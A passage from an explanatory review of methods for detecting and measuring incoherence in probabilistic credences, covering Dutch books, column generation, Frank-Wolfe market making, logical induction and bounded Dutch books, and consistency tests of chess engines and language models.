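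*A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections* (Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, 2013) describes a later use of the method in a live play-money market on the 2012 elections. In seven weeks, 437 people made 3,137 trades. The market had 17,222 securities and 20,983 constraints. The search for violated inequalities produced only 261 of the constraints, and the program created the rest automatically with each new kind of bet.

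One bet was that a party would win an unbroken chain of states from Canada to Mexico. The chance of this is at least the chance that the party wins every state on any particular route, so a shortest-path algorithm could find the route that gave the highest lower bound. The method depends heavily on finding a fast search like this for each kind of statement.

When the designers replayed the trades, linking the markets improved the logarithmic score for all three groups of bets. The Brier score improved only for the Senate, House and governors' races, and separate markets scored slightly better on the presidential races. Both election studies measured the accuracy of the final prices, so they do not show what share of the contradictions in a language model's answers the same inequalities would catch.

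### Column generation

Constraint generation tests credences against a set that is too large, while column generation starts with a set that is too small, the weighted averages of a few atoms, and adds more atoms as needed. The name comes from the incidence matrix M, in which each atom is a column.

Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, describes a version that uses a SAT solver:

1. Choose a few atoms and weights that reproduce the credences, even if some of the atoms break the logical rules.
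2. Solve a linear program that moves as much weight as possible off the rule-breaking atoms. Its solution also supplies a trial set of bets that would make a profit on every permitted atom found so far.
3. Ask the SAT solver for a permitted atom on which the trial bets earn less than that profit.
4. If the solver finds one, add it and return to step 2. If it proves that none exists, the bets are a Dutch book. If no weight remains on rule-breaking atoms, the credences are coherent.

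In one of Finger's examples, a doctor believes that a disease requires at least two of three genes, but each gene is present in only 60% of patients. The starting weights can be 0.4 on having no genes, which breaks the rule, and 0.6 on having all three. The atom with genes 1 and 2 is also on the starting list, with no weight. The method can then proceed like this:

| Round | Rule-breaking weight | Trial bets | Atom on which they fail |
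|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | $1 on gene 2 | Genes 1 and 3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | $1 on gene 1 | Genes 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | $0.50 on each gene | None |

In the first round, the bet on gene 2 costs $0.60 and pays $1 on both permitted atoms found so far, but the solver then finds a permitted atom without gene 2, where the bet pays nothing. In the third round, the three bets together cost $0.90 and pay at least $1 for any patient with at least two of the genes. The guaranteed profit of at least $0.10 proves that the doctor's hypothesis conflicts with the data.

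If the method runs to the end, it correctly determines whether the credences are coherent. However, nobody has proved a polynomial limit on the number of rounds, and each round requires solving a SAT problem. An early paper on the approach, *Column Generation Methods for Probabilistic Logic*, reports solving problems with up to 140 variables and 300 clauses in reasonable time. Its algorithm also handles conditional probabilities and credences given as ranges, and it can find the smallest changes that would make the credences coherent.

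If a tester stops early, the profit on the atoms found so far is an upper limit on the arbitrage profit, because another atom could lower it. A violated inequality gives a lower limit, so a tester can run both methods and report the range. If the two limits are equal, the tester knows the exact profit without having listed all the atoms.

### The Frank-Wolfe method

Kroer and colleagues also collect atoms one at a time, but their aim is to find the nearest coherent prices. They use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a general method for minimising a convex function F over a convex set. Here F(μ) is the distance from the stated prices to a coherent point μ. The algorithm repeats three steps:

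1. Among all weighted averages of the atoms found so far, find the point μ with the smallest F.
2. Work out the direction in which F falls fastest from μ, and find the atom z that lies furthest in that direction.
3. Add z to the collection.

The second step is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each statement is a variable that is either 0 or 1, and the logical rules are linear inequalities, so the user doesn't have to write out the polytope or its corners. Integer programming is NP-hard in general, but Kroer and colleagues expected modern solvers to handle typical cases.

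The method also calculates how far it might still be from the best answer. The Frank-Wolfe gap is

g(μ) = max over atoms z of ∇F(μ) · (μ − z)

where ∇F is the vector of slopes of F. Because F is convex, the true minimum is somewhere between F(μ) − g(μ) and F(μ). For the host with three guests, with squared distance as F and a start from the atoms where at most one guest comes, the method needs five rounds:

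| Round | Squared distance | Gap | Atom added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.667 | All three come |
| 2 | 0.058 | 0.077 | A and B come |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.111 | A and C come |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.200 | B and C come |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0 | None |

After four rounds, the squared distance is at most 0.050, but the gap is larger than that, so the credences could still be coherent. The fifth round rules this out. The gap can rise from one round to the next, as it does here.

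In the market, F is the Bregman divergence whose minimum equals the largest profit a bettor can guarantee. Moving the prices to μ guarantees a profit of at least F(μ) − g(μ). If the market maker waits until the gap g(μ) is at most a tenth of F(μ), it is guaranteed at least 90% of the available profit. If a new trade interrupts the calculation, the market maker uses the best point found so far, or leaves the prices unchanged if no point guarantees a profit. A tester could report both limits on the minimum of F.

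The slope of the logarithmic measure becomes infinite as a price approaches 0 or 1. Kroer and colleagues solve this problem by shrinking the polytope slightly towards an interior point, then undoing the shrinkage as the search proceeds. To find such a point, they use the solver to check whether each statement can still be true and whether it can still be false. These checks also identify statements that the known results have already settled. Language models often output credences of exactly 0 or 1, so a tester would need a similar precaution with the logarithmic measure, but not with squared distance.

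### The 2010 basketball tournament

Kroer and colleagues tested the method on bets from Predictalot, a game that Yahoo ran for the 2010 US college basketball tournament. The tournament had 64 teams and 63 games, which gave 2⁶³ possible outcomes, or about 9 × 10¹⁸. They replayed 63,689 of the 93,036 bets, including comparisons such as "Duke wins more games than Cornell". They compared separate markets, markets linked by a fixed set of inequalities as in constraint generation, and markets that also used the Frank-Wolfe method.

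They allowed 30 minutes for each projection onto the marginal polytope. No projection finished in that time until 45 games had been settled, which left 18 games and at most 262,144 outcomes. From then on, the full projection improved the average log likelihood of the actual results by a median of 38% compared with using the inequalities alone. For the bets people had bought, the median improvement was 9%. Averaged over the whole tournament, the improvements were only about 3% and 2%.

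The experiment therefore shows that exact projection is useful once a problem is small enough, but it doesn't show that exact projection was practical for 2⁶³ outcomes. The initial checks for statements that were already settled ran quickly even at full size, and they improved the prices slightly before any projection had finished. Kroer and colleagues replayed 22 days of trading in about five hours on an ordinary workstation. A tester with one list of credences could allow far more time for a single projection.

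### Sampling and structured distributions

Predictalot itself had set its prices by random sampling. To estimate the probability that a bet wins, a program draws many outcomes from the market's current distribution and counts how often the bet wins, weighting the outcomes to correct for how it drew them. The estimates became unstable as the tournament went on because the sampled outcomes no longer matched the market's distribution well. The game also used separate samples for the quoted and final prices, so some traders paid a price quite different from the one they had seen.

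A more basic limit of sampling in a coherence test is that bets that profit on all of a million sampled atoms might still lose on an atom outside the sample. The result is therefore an upper limit on the arbitrage profit, as in column generation when it stops early. Random sampling is also a slow way to find the few atoms on which a carefully chosen set of bets loses.

Some problems have enough structure to make exact calculation easy. In a knockout tournament, we can assign a probability to every possible pairing and assume that earlier results do not affect it. For 64 teams, this takes 2,016 numbers instead of 2⁶³. The chance that a team wins in a given round then follows from the chances that it and its possible opponents got that far. Abernethy and colleagues report that an LMSR can efficiently price bets that a team wins its game in a certain round of such a tournament, and bets that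 one team beats another if they meet. They mention a similar result for quantities that form a tree, where each value is the sum of the values directly below it, as when regional totals add up to a national one.

A Bayesian network applies the same idea to other subjects. For each statement, it records the few others that the statement directly depends on and the conditional probabilities. If each of fifty statements depends on at most two others, 200 numbers are enough to describe a complete distribution over about 10¹⁵ atoms. If a network reproduces a model's credences, those credences are coherent. If no network of the chosen form reproduces them, they may still be coherent, because they may require a connection that the chosen form leaves out.

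### Repairing yes/no answers

Researchers have mostly applied solvers to language models' yes/no answers, which are easier to handle than credences because they are consistent if a single atom agrees with all of them. If the answers conflict, a MAXSAT solver can find the atom that agrees with the most answers, or with the answers that have the greatest total weight. Suppose a model answers yes to both "Is a whale a fish?", with a weight of 0.6, and "Is a whale a mammal?", with a weight of 0.9. Given the rule that nothing is both a fish and a mammal, the solver keeps the second answer and reverses the first.

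Two early systems, BeliefBank (2021) and ConCoRD (2022), took this general approach. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* describes both as enforcing consistency when the model answers rather than during training. More recent work often returns the solver's result to the model. In *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026), the rules of Sudoku are fixed, but the solver can reject numbers the model has placed. The solver keeps a largest consistent set of placements, which is returned to the model as feedback. With this feedback, the model solves more puzzles, particularly when it has to fill in the whole board.

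*From Errors to Proofs* (2026) tests a different kind of feedback on programs that a model writes for a constraint solver. When a program has no solution, the model receives a minimal set of its own constraints that contradict each other. One problem was a colouring puzzle that had no solution. When the model was told only that its program had failed, it weakened a correct rule and returned a wrong colouring. It kept the rule and correctly reported that the puzzle was impossible when it received the conflicting constraints. This suggests that a model asked to revise its credences might do better with the Dutch book than with only an incoherence score, although the experiment tested the revision of programs rather than credences.

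Repairing yes/no answers can't replace testing credences. A forecaster who gives each of three runners a ⅓ chance of winning is coherent, but would answer no to "will this runner win?" for each one. Given the rule that one runner must win, a solver would change one answer to yes and turn reasonable uncertainty into a confident guess. Incoherent credences can also produce consistent answers. For example, credences of 0.9 in a statement and 0.3 in its negation add up to 1.2, but become a consistent yes and no.

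### Use on language models' credences

No published work appears to have used constraint generation, column generation or the Frank-Wolfe market maker to test a language model's credences. One likely reason is that the lists of questions have been short. Andrews and Sarkar needed at most 256 atoms for their questions about one stock, so they could solve the full linear program directly. The market methods would be useful for something like the fifty-state election, where the full program is too large to solve directly.

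The closest work projects credences onto small polytopes. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, studies systems that send related questions to separate language models. In one example, four models each estimated the chance that the largest US flotation of an AI startup in 2026 would come from a particular sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, but the answers added up to 2.50 instead of 1. Kotawala corrects the answers by projecting them alternately onto the constraints within each model's questions and the constraints that link the models, until the result settles. This finds the nearest coherent credences by straight-line distance. The method needs the full set of constraints in advance, which is feasible for a negation or a four-way choice but not for a long list of arbitrary combinations.

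Kotawala also found that projection clearly improved the Brier score for negations, conjunctions and sets of exclusive options, but that the gain for disjunctions was small and statistically uncertain. Kotawala attributes the weaker result to questions whose recorded outcomes broke the assumed rule for "or". Moving credences to obey a rule that the outcomes break can make them less accurate.

*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) studies Bregman projection, the main operation in Kroer and colleagues' market, as a way to improve models. It proves that projecting a model onto a convex set brings it closer to a reference distribution in the set. It also considers reference distributions that are only close to the set, the more realistic case if some of the assumed relations are wrong.

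One experiment in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* resembles the search for violated inequalities. A small neural network, acting as the bettor, divided its budget among eight bundles of bets. Four exploited a real logical relation, and four were decoys based on a false one. The network's only inputs were the model's prices and surface features such as negation words and the overlap between sentences. It learned to put 75% of its budget on the real bundles, up from about half at the start. The experimenters had generated the statements from templates and supplied the eight bundles, so the network did not have to find contradictions in ordinary text.

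## How much coherence can be expected of a limited reasoner

A calculation that is too hard for a tester may also be too hard for the model under test. If a contradiction among a model's credences would take more than a thousand years of computing to find, it seems unfair to count that contradiction against the model. The rules of probability make no exception for such cases, so a tester has to decide separately how much coherence to expect.

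### Logical omniscience

A logical truth holds on every atom, so coherence requires a credence of 1 in it. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, because it applies even to truths that nobody has proved. For example, a mathematician who was 90% sure of Fermat's last theorem in 1980 was incoherent, even though Andrew Wiles did not prove it until 1994.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three versions of the requirement. The weakest covers only tautologies of propositional logic, such as "it will rain or it won't". A stronger one covers all logical truths, and the strongest covers all necessary truths, such as that nothing is both red and green all over. Even the weakest version is demanding, because recognising tautologies is as hard as SAT. A formula is a tautology exactly when no assignment of truth values makes its negation true.

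*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. We can settle this by calculation but not by observing the world. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it, meaning that "1 + 1 = 2" cannot be true unless the claim is too. A coherent person must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, a coherent person must give it a probability of 0.

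A sensible person who hasn't calculated a digit would give a credence of 0.1 to each of its ten possible values. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, gives a similar case of someone who is more confident that the 12th digit of pi is greater than 3 than that it is smaller. This is reasonable because six of the ten values are greater than 3 and only three are smaller. Schwarz adds that "credence" is a theoretical term. We observe people expressing such confidence, miscounting their change and playing bad chess moves, and a theory of credence has to explain this somehow.

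The ten credences of 0.1 add up to 1, as they should if exactly one value is right, but nine of the ten values are arithmetically impossible. A bettor who knows the digit can stake everything on the right value, paying $0.10 to collect $1, for an arbitrage profit of 0.9. By that measure, the sensible person is nine times as incoherent as someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain.

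The sensible person doesn't even score better on this measure, on average, than someone who picks a digit at random and claims to be certain of it. The guesser is coherent one time in ten and otherwise allows an arbitrage profit of 1, so the average profit is 0.9, the same as for the sensible person. The Brier score does separate them, since the summed squared error is 0.9 for the sensible person and averages 1.8 for the guesser.

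### The Dutch book argument

Why should anyone be coherent? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the traditional argument in four steps:

1. Someone with a credence of q in a statement should be willing to bet on it or against it at the corresponding price.
2. If a person's credences break the rules of probability, a clever bettor can combine such bets into a guaranteed profit.
3. The person's own beliefs therefore make a sure loss acceptable to them.
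4. So credences ought to obey the rules of probability.

The argument also depends on a converse theorem, that coherent credences never allow a Dutch book. Without this theorem, a reasoner who became coherent might still be open to a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the theorem independently in 1955.

The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that an argument parallel to the Dutch book argument recommends incoherence. Reversing every bet in a Dutch book produces what he calls a "Czech book", a set of bets on which the incoherent person is certain to win. His remedy is to assume that people accept bets on better-than-fair terms as well as fair ones. Coherent people can then also be guaranteed a gain when someone offers them a bargain, so incoherence has no special advantage, but only incoherent people accept bets that guarantee a loss.

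A different objection matters more for a limited reasoner. In the theorem, a loss is "sure" if it happens on every atom, even though nobody may be able to foresee it. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara noted in 1979 that even a person forced to bet may be safe if exploiting them requires knowing some very complicated logical truth. For example, a bettor who cannot calculate the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi doesn't know which of the ten bets on it to buy, so assigning a credence of 0.1 to each possible value carries no practical risk.

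Being exploitable by someone who knows more is different from having beliefs that conflict in a way one could notice. A bettor who knew the digit could profit, but so could a bettor who had already seen how a coin landed, and we don't call people irrational for being unsure about a coin.

The argument from accuracy, that some coherent credences would score better on every atom, has the same weakness. Arithmetic leaves only one possible atom for the digit, so the only coherent credences are those that give the correct digit probability 1. These would score better than ten credences of 0.1, but that doesn't help a reasoner who can't work out the digit.

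Limited computation does not excuse credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, because anyone can find the inconsistency by adding two numbers, and then exploit it. What is feasible also differs between reasoners. An ordinary computer can find the 87,653rd digit of pi in under a second, so a model that can run programs has less excuse for being unsure of that digit than one that has to answer at once.

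### Hacking's proposal

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that a logical fact should constrain only people who know it. In terms of atoms, a person's credences must come from weights on the atoms they have not yet ruled out, even if some of these are in fact impossible. Before anyone calculates the digit of pi, none of the ten values has been ruled out, so a credence of 0.1 in each is acceptable. After the calculation, nine are ruled out, so the credences have to change.

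This removes the demand for omniscience, but as Garrabrant and colleagues object, it leaves open what credences a person should have before a proof is available. Someone who knows nothing about the digit could give 0.91 to 7 and 0.01 to each other value without breaking any rule they know of. The proposal also sets a lower standard for lazy reasoners, because a reasoner who never checks whether one statement follows from another knows hardly any logical facts, so almost any credences it has are acceptable. Requiring coherence with what a reasoner could easily have found out would avoid this, but only if we can define "easily".

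### Whether partial coherence is worth having

Staffel (2019) argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* that a reasoner who cannot be fully coherent still benefits by degrees from coming closer. From any incoherent credences, there is a path towards coherence along which accuracy improves in every possible world and the possible loss to a Dutch book shrinks. *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of the book, contrasts goods that bring more benefit the closer one gets to the ideal with goods such as a dream job, where the second-best applicant gets nothing.

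Konek illustrates this in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* with a person whose credences are 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. Their summed squared error is 0.68 however the coin lands, and a bettor can be sure of winning $0.30 from them for every dollar staked. If they raise both credences to 0.35, the error falls to 0.545 and the sure loss to $0.15. At 0.5 each, the error is 0.5 and the sure loss is zero.

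But Konek objects that being harder to exploit is not the same as making better decisions. Suppose the person knows that the coin lands heads only 20% of the time, and must choose between two options:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Average at a 20% chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

Option G is better whenever the chance of heads is below one third. With a credence of 0.2 in heads, the person chooses correctly. If becoming more coherent raises that credence towards 0.5, the person switches to F once it passes one third, which is a worse choice. The right repair is to leave heads at 0.2 and raise tails to 0.8. Konek keeps Staffel's general strategy but measures how well credences guide action with proper scoring rules, which are also used to measure accuracy. If the rules for action and accuracy are similar enough, some path towards coherence is certain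 to improve both accuracy and the guidance of action.

*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2022) argues that learning can also make an incoherent reasoner less coherent. Suppose a reasoner has credences of 0.9 in a statement and 0.3 in its negation, then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the statement is false. Applying Bayes' rule to each credence separately turns odds of 9 to 1 into 9 to 4 for the statement, and odds of 3 to 7 into 12 to 7 for its negation. The new credences are about 0.69 and 0.63, so their sum, which should be 1, has risen from 1.20 to 1.32.

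### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, kept the Dutch book idea but limited the bettor's computing power. They imagine a reasoner who posts a price each day for every statement in a formal language, while a separate process publishes theorems over time. Traders see the price history and decide what to buy and sell. Only efficient traders count, meaning those that can compute their trades for day n in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

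Each day, a trader's holdings have a value on every atom that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

For example, suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs $0.50 and pays $1 if the statement is true, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's largest possible loss is $4.50, on day 9, when all nine shares could still turn out to be worthless. From day 10, each share is certainly worth $1, so the profit is $0.50 times the number of days and keeps growing. These prices therefore fail the criterion.

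Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one large trader and each day sets prices at which that trader would not trade. Such prices are guaranteed to exist only if traders adjust their orders gradually as prices change. For example, consider a statement that is true if and only if its own price is below $0.50. A trader who buys below $0.50 and sells at or above it would trade at every price, but one who shifts gradually from buying to selling would do neither at some price in between.

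*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short account of the theory, explains why this one criterion has so many consequences. If an efficient method could spot a pattern in logic that the prices ignored forever, a trader could use the method to exploit them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. A logical inductor must have the following properties:

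- By day n, its price for "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" is close to 1 once n is large enough, however long the program takes to run.
- Its prices for the three separate outputs add up to nearly 1, even while it can't tell which output is right. If the sum were above 1.05 infinitely often, a trader could sell one share of each output every time and keep at least $0.05 after the program finished.
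- If no efficient method can predict certain distant digits of pi, its price for each such digit being a 7 approaches 0.1.

Ideally, a limited reasoner respects relations that are easy to state, such as that exactly one value is right, and remains uncertain about facts it can't yet calculate.

A logical inductor's prices converge, and the limiting prices are fully coherent. Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee by itself. Even a reasoner that gives every statement a credence of 0 until someone proves it, and 1 afterwards, ends up certain of every theorem. The more useful guarantees concern patterns that a logical inductor learns before the statements involved are proved.

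However, none of these guarantees applies on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues set no limit on how long the learning takes. They also proved that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. For example, setting every price to zero on day 23 would let traders make a profit that day, but not an unlimited one. Any finite set of contradictory answers is therefore compatible with the criterion, so no test of a language model could show that the model violates it. The algorithm is also impractical because it uses computing resources inefficiently and cannot choose which questions to work on.

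### Bounded Dutch books

A test needs a limit that applies to a finite set of answers. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Daniel Dragonevskiy, September 2026) proposes such a limit and uses it to define understanding. The definition uses a set of inference rules and a set of ways to ask each question. A model understands a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if no set of bets on at most k statements linked by one of the rules guarantees a profit above ε for a total stake of 1. With k = 2, a bettor can exploit inconsistencies between a statement and its negation, or between two wordings of one statement. With k = 3, the bettor can also exploit inconsistencies in conjunctions and in chains such as "A is taller than B, B is taller than C, so A is taller than C".

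For example, the contradiction in the host's six credences about three guests appears only when all six are combined, which allows a profit of about 0.083. If the rules allow bets on any group of statements, the host understands the guest list to degree (5, 0) but not to degree (6, 0.08).

For a fixed k, checking whether credences meet the definition takes polynomial time. For example, fifty statements form only 19,600 groups of three. Checking whether a given list of credences is fully coherent may be hard, but a reasoner who calculates every credence from one small table of weighted atoms is automatically coherent. Dragonevskiy is therefore mistaken to infer from the NP-completeness of full checking that any limited reasoner can be coherent only up to some level. It is hard to be both coherent and well informed, or to find even one permitted atom when the basic statements obey complicated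 rules.

The definition sensibly allows a model to assign a probability of 0.1 to each possible value of the digit of pi, unless the inference rules include the calculation of that digit. But a model can meet the definition and still plainly lack understanding. Dragonevskiy acknowledges that a model that consistently believed the Earth was flat would pass, as would one that answered 50% to every question his rules cover.

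His own training experiment produced models of this type. He penalised the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B for the profit a bettor could make from its credences in pairs of statements. Across four runs, the median profit from negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but in two of them, accuracy on questions that required a chain of comparisons dropped to chance. Some credences had moved to 0.5, and others had become extreme and mutually consistent but unrelated to the truth. When he added a reward for accuracy on known facts, eight of ten new runs met his standard for avoiding such a collapse.

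A low score can also reflect overconfidence. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the typical profit within one question format was almost zero, but nearly all its credences were close to 0 or 1. Such credences pass a negation check whenever the yes/no answers are consistent, whether or not the confidence is justified. Dragonevskiy accepts that coherence is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge. "Bounded coherence" would be a clearer name for the measured quantity.

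The evidence for these levels is mixed. Dragonevskiy predicted that training on pairs of statements would not improve coherence on groups of three. In the four-run experiment, coherence on conjunctions did not clearly improve. But in the later ten-run experiment, the average profit from chains of comparisons fell from 0.0036 in the original model to 0.0015, even though he had not trained the model on them. The number of statements in a conflict therefore doesn't reliably predict which conflicts a model will learn to avoid.

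Limited computing power does not explain every conflict. When Dragonevskiy asked the same question in two formats, a bettor could make an average profit of 0.15 against the 1.5B model and 0.064 against the 7B model, although comparing two answers to one question requires no logic. He suggests that a model may treat the style of a question as evidence about the claim. Suppose half the people who wrote a model's training text affirm a claim and half deny it, and that 60% of those who affirm it write formally, compared with 40% of those who deny it. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after an informal one. A bettor can use the difference to gain $0.20 on a $1 bet whether or not the claim is true. The style of a text is evidence about its writer, but the style of a user's question is not evidence about the claim.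 More computing power would not remove this conflict, because the model already predicts the text perfectly.

### Weighting violations by how easy they are to find

The arbitrage profit measures the size of a conflict but takes no account of how hard it is to find. The following examples show how misleading that can be:

| Credences | What the bettor has to do | Arbitrage profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain | Add two numbers | 0.1 |
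| The host's credences about three guests | Combine six credences | 0.083 |
| The credences that imply a three-colouring of Nevada and its neighbours | Find 16 conflicting credences among 66 | at least 0.02 |
| 0.1 in each value of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi | Calculate the digit | 0.9 |

The credences about pi have by far the highest score but are the most reasonable of the four. A fairer measure would give less weight to conflicts that take more work to find. One could run a fixed search program against the model's credences and record the largest guaranteed profit it has found after a second, a minute and an hour. The sooner a profit is found, the more it counts against the model. Reporting all three figures is better than merging them, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

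Bounded Dutch books count the statements involved in a conflict, which is a convenient but imperfect substitute for measuring the work needed to find it. If the credences in a hundred mutually exclusive results add up to 1.5, the conflict involves a hundred statements, but anyone can find it by addition. It might take centuries to find the conflict in a credence of 0.5 in an unproved theorem, even though only one statement is involved.

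An inconsistency that a search program finds easily may be hard for the model to detect. If a tester asks about a statement and its negation in separate conversations, the model can't compare its answers. It can compare them if both questions are in one conversation, so a conflict there deserves more weight. The tester can also follow Hacking and ask the model whether B follows from A. If the model answers yes but gives A a higher credence than B, its credences conflict with an implication it has just affirmed.

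Most of the conflicts that testers look for, including those in the work of Paleka and colleagues and of Andrews and Sarkar, are at the easy end of this scale, so computational limits don't excuse a model that fails these tests. For harder conflicts, the tester can show the model the bets and ask it to revise its credences. If the model can easily check that the bets always win but keeps its credences, the difficulty of finding the bets no longer excuses the incoherence.

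## What tests of language models have found

Failing a consistency check counts against a model only if the tester has the logical relations right, because a wrong relation can make coherent answers look incoherent.

### Where the logical relations come from

The safest method is to build the statements from a fixed list of outcomes. If a stock's return must fall into one of four bins, a program can work out how any two statements about the bins are related, so nobody has to interpret the sentences. This only works when the tester can list the outcomes in advance.

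Another method fills sentence templates with names or with facts from a database, such as "a golden retriever is a dog" and "every dog is a mammal". This produces thousands of questions with little work, but errors in the database carry over into the questions, and a template may be ambiguous. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, use the premise "Savir must be at the party" and expect a model to infer that Savir will probably be there. The inference is valid if "must" expresses certainty, but not if it means that Savir is obliged to go.

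For ordinary questions about politics or technology, a person or a language model usually writes the related versions and someone checks them. This method covers the most subjects but also allows the most errors. *From Prompts to Posteriors* takes questions from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench and adds handwritten negations and paraphrases. In one pair, the questions are whether Elon Musk will be removed as chief executive of Tesla before 2027 and whether he will still be chief executive on 1 January 2027. If Musk resigns, the answer to both is no. A forecaster can coherently give 5% to removal, 10% to resignation and 85% to Musk staying, but this counts as a violation because the two credences in the test add up to 90% rather than 100%.

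In another pair, the paper treats courts blocking a set of restrictions on postal voting as the same event as courts striking them down. But a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so blocking may be more likely. The language model Qwen-2.5-32B gave blocking a probability of 70% and striking down 60%. The paper lists this as a violation, but the two probabilities may be coherent.

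Such errors matter more as models improve. If 5% of the pairs on a list are faulty, a coherent model may fail up to 5% of the checks, and a tester could mistake those failures for a remaining weakness in the model.

### The first tests

The approach goes back to Fluri and colleagues and their tests of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The rules of chess supply the logical relations. Leela scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and they used four checks:

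- Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling should not change the score.
- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the score.
- Playing the move that Leela itself recommends should change the score very little.
- Exchanging the positions of White and Black should not change the score for the player to move.

| Check | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
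|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or mirrored board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanged colours | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended. Searching eight times as many continuations reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions to make the scores disagree more. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling, so a failure rate measured on random questions can greatly understate how often someone looking for failures would find them.

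One study tested two language models on questions about the future. It counted violations of logical consistency as strong if they exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as sports records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
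| Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows are not directly comparable. For Bayes' rule, Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of 0.04 counts as a strong violation. In the negation test, the sum of the probabilities of a statement and its negation has to differ from 1 by 0.2. The high failure rate for Bayes' rule is therefore partly a result of taking the square root.

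Random variation explained less than a fifth of the strong violations among paraphrases. Prompting GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together cut its strong negation violations from 10.9% to 2.9%. But violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. These increases may be due to chance, since there were only 104 sets of paraphrases and 51 sets of questions for Bayes' rule, but the prompt clearly did not make GPT-4 more coherent in general.

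Fluri and colleagues also applied this approach to decisions. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and it refused bail to 78 whom it would have released if their criminal records had been worse. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues later expanded the forecasting part of this work into ten checks with a common score.

### Fifteen models and 14 questions about a stock

Andrews and Sarkar avoided faulty relations by constructing every statement from four bins for a stock's return, measured in standard deviations: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. They chose 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date. In the prompt, they listed the stock's returns on the previous 60 trading days, in the same units and without naming the company, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range.

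Andrews and Sarkar asked each of the 14 possible questions in a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and several open models, and collected 365,100 answers across all versions of the experiment.

The open model GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with a mean arbitrage profit of 0.002, so its answers were on average within about 0.2 percentage points of a coherent set. The profit was still at least 0.001 for 48 of the 100 stock-date combinations, far more than rounding could cause.

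Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with a mean profit of 0.199, about four fifths of what a forecaster would allow by answering 50% to all 14 questions. That forecaster would allow a profit of 0.25 because the probabilities for the four bins would add up to 2 instead of 1.

The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, partly because nobody can predict a stock's daily return well. If returns followed a bell curve with the stated standard deviation, even a forecaster who knew that curve exactly would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 on these questions. Most of each model's score therefore reflects the market's unpredictability, whereas a coherent forecaster has an arbitrage profit of zero however unpredictable the market is. Andrews and Sarkar could reliably tell apart 101 of the 105 pairs of models by arbitrage profit, but only 32 by Brier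 score.

The two rankings were nevertheless similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. The accuracy figures may overstate how well several of the models forecast, because those models had training data from after the test dates and could have learned some of the actual returns.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single trading day two, five or ten years later, because a model can't look up returns that don't exist yet. The mean profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, each more than three times the profit for the next day.

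### Linked questions and irrelevant remarks

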